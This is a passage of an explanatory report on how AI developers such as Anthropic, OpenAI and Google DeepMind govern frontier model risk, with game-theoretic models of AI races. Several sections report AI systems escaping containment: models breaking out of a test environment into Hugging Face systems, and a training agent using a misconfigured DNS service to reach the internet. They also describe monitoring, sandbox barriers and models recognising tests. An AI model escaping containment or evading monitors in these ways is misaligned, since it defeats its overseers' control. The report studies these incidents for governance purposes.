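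But a list of controls can include unnecessary requirements and, like a fixed set of tests, can miss a danger. Anthropic's original ASL-2 security rules required protection against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the models stored under ASL-2 had not reached potentially harmful levels of capability.

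In the same revision, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It set the standard the safeguards had to meet, left the choice of controls more open, and introduced reports in which staff would collect evidence on capabilities and safeguards. Version 3.0 went further in February 2026. Anthropic now considers lists of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities and recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" instead. For known biological weapons, for example, the argument should show that using the model or stealing its weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the ASL names for its existing protections and promises, as a minimum, to maintain or improve on ASL-3.

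Such an argument resembles a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that operators use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a complement to frameworks, because a framework is a policy for the whole organisation and a safety case assesses one system. Developers could use safety cases to make internal decisions, and regulators could use them to check compliance. Writing the argument out also makes its weak points easier to find.

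Anthropic makes eight main claims about misalignment in its August report. Several concern how likely dangerous misalignment is and how much harm it would do, and others concern whether the company's controls would prevent a catastrophe anyway. The weakest of these covers severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe in that case, so its argument relies mostly on another claim, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

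Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says two of these reasons support only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That could undermine the alignment tests and its separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

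Anthropic set out its reasoning, so readers can find the weak points, but the company doesn't have to convince anyone outside it before proceeding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic promises a good argument and that "they decide what is a good argument". Anthropic partly concedes this. It accepts that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge the arguments of all relevant frontier developers.

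The better design probably depends on the threat. Computer security has decades of practice, so a list of controls for protecting weights could be fairly reliable as well as easy to audit, but nobody understands misalignment well enough to write an equally good list. Anthropic has moved to arguments for both threats, and above the ASL-3 minimum it has given up some checkable promises that it could probably have kept.

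### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic makes these arguments in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models it thinks could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and described the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model Anthropic calls Model 2.

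Anthropic's specialists first assess each threat and write a draft. They describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave and how well the safeguards work, and then assess the absolute risk that remains. They must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

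Other employees then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic tried this with its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). An internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the draft and commented on the passages the company planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, and it must arrange a full external review if a report on a model past the automated-research threshold is heavily redacted.

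The draft and the criticism next go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They don't have to accept the criticism. After approving the report, they must send it, along with the criticism and their decisions, to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects a majority of the board. The board and the Trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it, and their approval is necessary only when the case for proceeding depends heavily on marginal risk.

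Anthropic can release models between Risk Reports, but when it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could use such a model for weeks before outsiders read about its risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how it made any internal decision to go ahead with such a model and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

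Employees are an important check on this process because they can report suspected violations anonymously and without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material was too sensitive to share that widely as the company grew. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

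Giving the chief executive the final decision fits normal practice in other industries, even though the chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five AI frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards make top management accountable, so that the people who set a company's priorities know about the risks, and require a separate body to oversee management. Anthropic has both, but it is unclear how much its overseers can do when they hear about a decision only after it has been made.

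### What the August 2026 report concluded

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated none of its four threats above "low". Two of the four ratings had worsened since February, according to ai.rud.is' commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

- **Misalignment in high-stakes settings** rose from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.
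- **Known chemical and biological weapons** also got a worse rating, which Anthropic applied retroactively to its February verdict after finding a gap in its safeguards.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons** did not get a worse rating.
- **Automated AI research** stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had become too good for the company's best task-based tests to measure further progress.

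METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The gap in Anthropic's safeguards was that its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and Anthropic knows more about them, so the gap was probably less dangerous than a similar failure in a public product. Still, Anthropic had published its February assessment without knowing that one of its main safeguards was partly switched off. A list of controls wouldn't have prevented this either, unless somebody had checked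 that the classifiers were running everywhere they should.

Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, which is an argument for publishing risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that he had been sceptical of them but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming information it could have kept private. Anthropic's report had less effect on what the company built. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but according to Axios the company was not slowing development broadly.

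### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with a High capability. A model with a Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two documents that inform the decision to proceed. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI designed the safeguards and verified that they work.

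The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group therefore has less formal power than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve a Risk Report along with the chief executive. In practice the difference may be small, since a chief executive could probably replace an uncooperative officer.

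An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of reviewing models mainly before release. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a pre-release review could not have stopped it.

OpenAI has since added checks earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour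 that is hard to predict, and safety arguments about AI are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model. The fullest account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

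During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models behind three barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has an off switch.

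An escape at OpenAI shows why both speed and monitoring matter. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster off switch wouldn't have helped much if OpenAI spent most of that time deciding whether to use it. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

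In internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, and it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. The company can no longer rely mainly on containment, so it first tests the model's alignment and how easy the model is to monitor, which depends partly on whether the model writes down any intention to cheat. OpenAI also replays records of past coding sessions to see how the new model tends to behave, and it installs the same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public.

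After release, many more people use the model, and some will try to make it cause harm. OpenAI therefore runs further safety tests before release, publishes the results, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. It also searches for misuse across several accounts, since a single conversation may look harmless. Like Anthropic, it gives vetted researchers and defenders more access than the public gets.

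This process specifies containment in much more detail than a threshold and a release decision would, but OpenAI's staff still judge whether the evidence is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group sometimes reviews the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law. It applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only when they might get around human oversight.

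### How Google DeepMind decides

When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve a response plan, according to the company rule quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025. The rule's examples are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Because it joins the three with "and/or", an outsider can't tell which of them must agree.

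Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework called for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that had reached a critical level. The company extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research, a year before OpenAI proposed safety cases for training.

Some of these differences may come from the companies' structures. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas Google develops it within a much larger business, and that there is little guidance on how to assign responsibility in each case. They also found that most frameworks don't specify clearly, or at all, whether the people responsible for safety will have enough resources. That could matter more than the order in which committees approve a document, because reviewers without enough time or staff are unlikely to find much.

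### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

A Risk Report covers the safeguards Anthropic already has. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in version 3.0 of the policy, sets out the improvements it hopes to make. The Roadmap has sections on security, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and public policy. Anthropic calls the entries public goals, not "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. It can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them.

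Anthropic hopes that publishing a goal will push its teams to do difficult work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. This is plausible, since missing a public goal is embarrassing. But embarrassment is the only penalty, and a company that sets its own goals can avoid it by choosing easy ones.

Anthropic has met at least one fairly demanding goal early. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed by the target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The goal had a date and a standard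 of comparison, which makes it more informative than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic did the comparison itself.

The goal for moonshot security projects was easier to meet because Anthropic at first promised only to launch them, which does not by itself protect the model weights. On 2 April 2026, it announced that it had launched them and replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. This made the Roadmap more demanding, as the company had intended.

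In October Anthropic added a goal on the speed of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company plans to have a policy framework by January 15, 2027, because rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough if research moves too fast.

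## Why one developer's restraint is a collective action problem

A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears most of the burden itself. It may lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier, while its rivals and everyone else a disaster would have harmed share the benefit. Incentives like these can create a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

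### A race between two labs

A game with made-up numbers shows how this happens. Two labs each choose to be Careful or Fast. If they choose the same speed, each earns 10 from the market. If only one is Fast, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. Going Fast also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would hurt both labs. Each lab's expected loss, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, is 0 if both are Careful, 4 if one is Fast and 8 if both are.

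| Lab A | Lab B | Market earnings (A, B) | Expected loss for each | Payoff (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10, 10 | 0 | 10, 10 |
| Fast | Careful | 16, 4 | 4 | 12, 0 |
| Careful | Fast | 4, 16 | 4 | 0, 12 |
| Fast | Fast | 10, 10 | 8 | 2, 2 |

If lab A expects lab B to be Careful, A gets a payoff of 10 by being Careful and 12 by being Fast. If A expects B to be Fast, A gets 0 by being Careful and 2 by being Fast. Fast is better by 2 in both cases, so A chooses it whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each lab ends up with 2 when both could have had 10 by being Careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

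This can happen even when neither lab is reckless or wrong about the danger. If A speeds up while B stays Careful, A gains 6 in the market and accepts an expected loss of 4. B loses 6 in the market and faces the same expected loss of 4, but A has no reason to take B's losses into account.

A promise to be Careful doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab still gains 2 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise does solve it. Suppose the penalty is 3. If its rival is Careful, a lab gets 9 by being Fast and 10 by being Careful. If its rival is Fast, it gets −1 by being Fast and 0 by being Careful. The lab should therefore be Careful whatever its rival does.

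Liability could provide the penalty. If a Fast lab had to compensate a Careful one for its expected loss of 4, racing would no longer be worthwhile. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of AI races, assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety, so careful developers have less to fear from careless ones. That assumption fits a failed product better than a catastrophe, which would also hurt competitors and the public.

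### When the labs only need to trust each other

Now suppose one Fast lab is almost as dangerous as two, so that each lab's expected loss with one Fast lab is 7 instead of 4. If only one lab is Fast, it now gets 16 − 7 = 9 and its Careful rival gets 4 − 7 = −3. The other payoffs stay the same.

A lab that expects its rival to be Careful should now be Careful too, since it gets 10 rather than 9. If it expects its rival to be Fast, it should still be Fast, since it gets 2 rather than −3. Neither lab gains by switching alone when both are Careful or when both are Fast. This is an assurance game, in which a lab is willing to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

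How confident it needs to be depends on the payoffs. If *p* is the probability that the rival is Careful, the lab can expect:

- Careful: 10*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 3
- Fast: 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* + 2

Being Careful is better only when *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. A lab that is 80% sure of its rival's restraint would still race, even though both labs prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. They need credible assurance, such as evidence from inspectors both trust. A penalty could also help, but it would have to exceed 5 to keep a lab Careful when it expected its rival to be Fast.

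Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. Four of them correspond to payoffs in the game:

- a large shared gain from cooperating (the 10)
- a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival (the 12 or the 9)
- a small loss from being exploited (the 0 or the −3)
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates (the 2, which would be lower)

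The fifth is trust, or a high *p*. These conditions can partly substitute for one another. If the payoff for being Careful alone were 1 instead of −3, a lab would need only 50% confidence that its rival would be Careful too.

It is hard to tell which game real developers are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But the remarks show only that the two men prefer a joint pause to a joint race, as the labs do in both games. They don't show what either company would do if it could secretly carry on while its rivals paused.

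*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the prisoner's dilemma by arguing that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is not in a racer's own interest, because it raises catastrophic risks and makes opponents more likely to race. With the market numbers above, a lab gains by racing against a Careful rival only if the expected loss from one Fast lab is below 6. Companies that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

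### Catching a lab that cheats

Labs that can watch each other have another way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B stays Careful unless it catches A being Fast, in which case B becomes Fast too. If B catches cheating with probability *q*, A can expect this from cheating:

12(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 12 − 10*q*

Honest restraint has a payoff of 10 for A, so A has no reason to cheat if *q* is above 0.2. B's threat to race is also credible, because B is better off racing once it knows A is racing. In the assurance game a lab never gains by cheating, so monitoring is needed only to make each lab confident that the other is holding back.

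A one-in-five chance of detection is enough to deter A only if B's response wipes out A's whole advantage. If A had already secured half of that advantage before being caught, it would be left with 7 instead of 2. A's expected payoff from cheating would then be 12 − 5*q*, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 0.4 to deter it. Slow detection therefore deters less, even if it is certain.

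Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this problem as a game between two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. Over a wide range of conditions, they can sustain this by threatening to race forever if either firm departs from this pace. The threat works whenever both firms would earn more from permanent pacing than from permanent racing.

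This arrangement can break down if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and each firm can hide its progress for six months. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing holds only if the delay is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

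### Models of AI races

The two-lab game leaves out differences in skill, races between many companies and gradual changes in pace. Economists and AI researchers have built more detailed models that include some of these, but the models' results depend heavily on their assumptions.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. All the teams have the same "enmity" *e*, which measures how much they mind losing. At an *e* of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

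If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the probability of disaster is:

1 − μ / (*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams. (The probability is zero when μ is at least *en*.) With μ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears, because neither gains enough from winning to justify cutting safety.

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the risk from 50% to 67%. A leader with a large advantage can take precautions and stay ahead, but one with a rival close behind can't, and close races are common enough to raise the average risk.

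This is compatible with the case for monitoring because the models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how close the race is and choose their precautions once, so they can't respond if another team cuts corners. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so seeing what a rival is doing makes cooperation easier.

Transparency can still backfire, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Both firms always race until disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms will probably stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make matters worse at first, because a firm may prefer to wait until it has seen its rival stop. Even faster detection makes stopping first attractive again.

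The level of danger matters too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the risk created by racing. If *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers them, the cutoffs are:

(1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent pacing is unstable because both firms earn more by racing. The firms then have no collective action problem between them, although the public may still be worse off. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. Above 1, endless racing is unstable because a leader would rather slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

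Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm gives up less speed by keeping pace with it. At *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. If the danger from getting ahead of safety research stays the same, a level of risk that once led only to racing could then support pacing.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint would achieve when three labs are competing. He models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

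Gan measures risk as a cumulative hazard *H*, a running total that gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month's delay if it reduced *H* by at least 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for the wait. A racing lab would need a reduction of about 8.25 points:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π = 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly cost of waiting. The first term is three times as large as under the common rule because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second term comes from competition. In it, κ measures how much a one-month head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Most of the pressure to race therefore comes from the prize.

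| Who slows down | Share of computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule would, even though its rivals slow down somewhat in response. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

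These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% risk comes from another group's scenario, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. When he started from a risk of 25%, the gap was smaller, but the common rule still reduced the risk to 3.8%.

All these models assume that people calculate carefully. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a simplified race. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that restraint can be mutual, but it also suggests that a company that loses its lead may become less careful. The volunteers risked far less than a company does, so the result is better evidence of the direction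 of these effects than of their size.

### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

Some people argue that a careful developer shouldn't pause alone, because less careful rivals would then lead frontier development. Anthropic gave this reason when it changed its policy in 2026.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't support this argument by itself, because a pause by A makes the world safer even if B doesn't join. When both labs are Fast, each expects to lose 8 from disaster. If A becomes Careful and B stays Fast, that expected loss halves to 4. A's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and B's rises from 2 to 12, so the pause hurts A and helps B. In the assurance game, the same change also lowers the expected loss, but only from 8 to 7.

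The argument therefore needs the further premise that giving up the lead reduces safety by more than A's slower pace improves it. In the prisoner's dilemma, A's slower pace lowers the expected loss by 4, so giving up the lead would have to raise it by more than 4.

A lead could plausibly matter that much. If A is much more careful than B, the most advanced models will have weaker safeguards once B is in front. A may also need frontier models to do useful safety research, and governments and other companies may listen to A less if it falls behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more precautions as its lead grows when capabilities are public, so a developer that is far ahead can give up some of its lead for safety. Rivals might even speed up when A slows down. Gan found that, with three labs, a small slowdown can have this effect if the prize is worth less than three times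 what each lab would keep without winning it.

One lab's withdrawal could also slow the others. A leading lab pushes its rivals to move faster and its products show them what is possible, so that pressure weakens if it stops. In Gan's main case, the other labs slow down and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. But Gan assumes that all the labs are equally careful, so his result doesn't show what happens when the most careful one withdraws.

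The argument is also easy to abuse, because any company can believe that it is the careful one. If A and B each think the other is more dangerous, both will keep racing, and each will believe it is contributing to safety. To accept the argument, outsiders would need evidence that a company is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead to reduce risk.

Even a company that is right to think its rival is less careful has reason to want a joint pause. Suppose the expected loss is 9 if company B races alone but only 4 if A, the more careful company, does. B would get 16 − 9 = 7 by breaking a joint pause, less than the 10 it gets by keeping it. A would get 16 − 4 = 12 by breaking it, more than the 10 it gets by keeping it. If B understood how dangerous its own racing was, only A would need a penalty to keep its promise.

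Much also depends on the kind of pause A has in mind. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if other companies don't follow. The company would define the pause in its own terms and move its researchers to alignment and products, so it could keep earning money and working on safety. Irving was replying to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, whom he accuses of attacking a weaker version of the idea.

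In the prisoner's dilemma, a short pause might be worth trying. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over time, and A pauses for the first tenth of the race. If B ignores the pause, A loses a tenth of the 2 it would get if both raced, or 0.2. If B follows and both remain Careful, each gets 10. A 3% chance that B will follow is therefore enough to justify the pause. B has a reason to follow, because racing through the pause and then competing with A at full speed would earn it only 3 (12 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9).

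This assumes that A can return to an equal position when it resumes. If a short pause means permanently losing the lead, A loses much more. In one example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm slightly ahead slows to the speed of safety research until its rival catches up, then races again. It earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, because the period without risk makes up for most of the lost lead. The loss would be larger in a market where small leads were decisive.

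A company could instead promise to pause only once its rivals do. Irving doubts this is easier to arrange, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond. Pausing first at least gives the others a definite action to respond to.

The case against pausing unilaterally is strongest for a long, complete halt by a company that is well ahead of its rivals and clearly more careful. It is much weaker for a short pause with a planned end. Nobody has measured how much a lead at the frontier improves safety, and the theoretical models either leave out differences in care between companies or assume a value for them.

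### The race to the bottom and the race to the top

When companies respond to one another's shortcuts, a prisoner's dilemma can become a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals do the same to keep up, and the process repeats. Askell and colleagues point out that this could continue until winning was barely worthwhile. The companies could end up in much the same competitive positions as before, but with more dangerous products.

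Other industries also reward speed, but drug companies don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulation, liability and customers had raised the lowest standard a company can get away with. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, many of the victims of an accident would not be customers, and a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. If progress is very fast, courts and regulators may respond too late.

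The race between AI companies may be less intense than the collective action argument suggests, since being first isn't always an advantage. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and it may face clearer regulations. If late entrants do well in AI, companies gain less from moving fast and have less reason to cut corners.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a process that works in the other direction, which he calls a "Race to the Top". One company adopts a responsible practice, and its rivals copy it to avoid losing good people or customers. When candidates choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes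 seen similar effects with customers and the media. He uses the phrase to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good reputation would have to be worth more than 2 to a Careful lab to keep it from racing. The threat of losing customers could also deter it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people discover a developer's unsafe conduct and refuse to use its products. If a lab racing against a Careful rival faced this outcome with probability *p*, its expected payoff would be 16(1 − *p*) − 4, or 12 − 16*p*. Racing would be worse than being Careful once *p* exceeded one in eight. Customers could therefore have a large effect, but only if they could recognise unsafe conduct and were willing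 to leave.

The evidence for a race to the top is suggestive. Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its first, which fits Amodei's account, but most did so only after a joint promise in Seoul. Amodei also has an interest in the strategy, and his stories about recruitment concern practices that other companies could adopt without falling behind their rivals. Job candidates and customers can notice a published policy or a new safety team. They are less likely to reward a company for delaying a model, especially if a rival offers a better one in the meantime.

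Better safety practices may encourage companies to move faster. Gan tested what would happen if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The labs responded by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk fell to about 4%.

Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy has a tension. A company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He still thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he now wants governments and companies to control the pace of development together.

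## Framework clauses that depend on what competitors do

A developer that doesn't want to be the only careful company can make its promises depend on what its rivals do. The earliest clauses of this kind let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor behaved recklessly. Anthropic's 2026 policy has clauses that instead require more of the company when its competitors are careful or far behind.

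### Clauses for lowering safeguards

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the company's example, in which a clearly bad actor is scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have fitted this description. Anthropic also said it would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

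The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not promise to remain safer than the developer that had triggered the clause.

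Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, similarly notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He concedes, however, that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Anthropic had put the clause in a footnote, which probably contributed to that impression.

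OpenAI set stricter terms in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep them more protective than the other developer's. It must publicly acknowledge the change and share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still more protective.

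Two companies bound by OpenAI's terms couldn't keep undercutting each other, because neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But the least careful developer would still set the standard, and everyone else could settle just above it. For some safeguards, it is also hard to confirm that the trigger has been met. OpenAI can try to jailbreak a rival's public chatbot, but it can't easily find out how well the rival protects its model weights.

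Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant developers adopted them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. It did not specify which actions by other developers would affect its decision, or commit to remaining more careful than the least careful company.

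A company can also take account of its rivals in how it defines a threshold. According to METR's survey, Meta bases its thresholds on whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If Meta counts competitors' models among the existing alternatives, a rival's release could keep Meta's own model below the threshold. Meta would then need only weaker safeguards, without having to announce that it had lowered them. For biological weapons, OpenAI and Google avoid this by comparing their models with a 2021 baseline and a world without generative AI, respectively.

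### Anthropic's three scenarios

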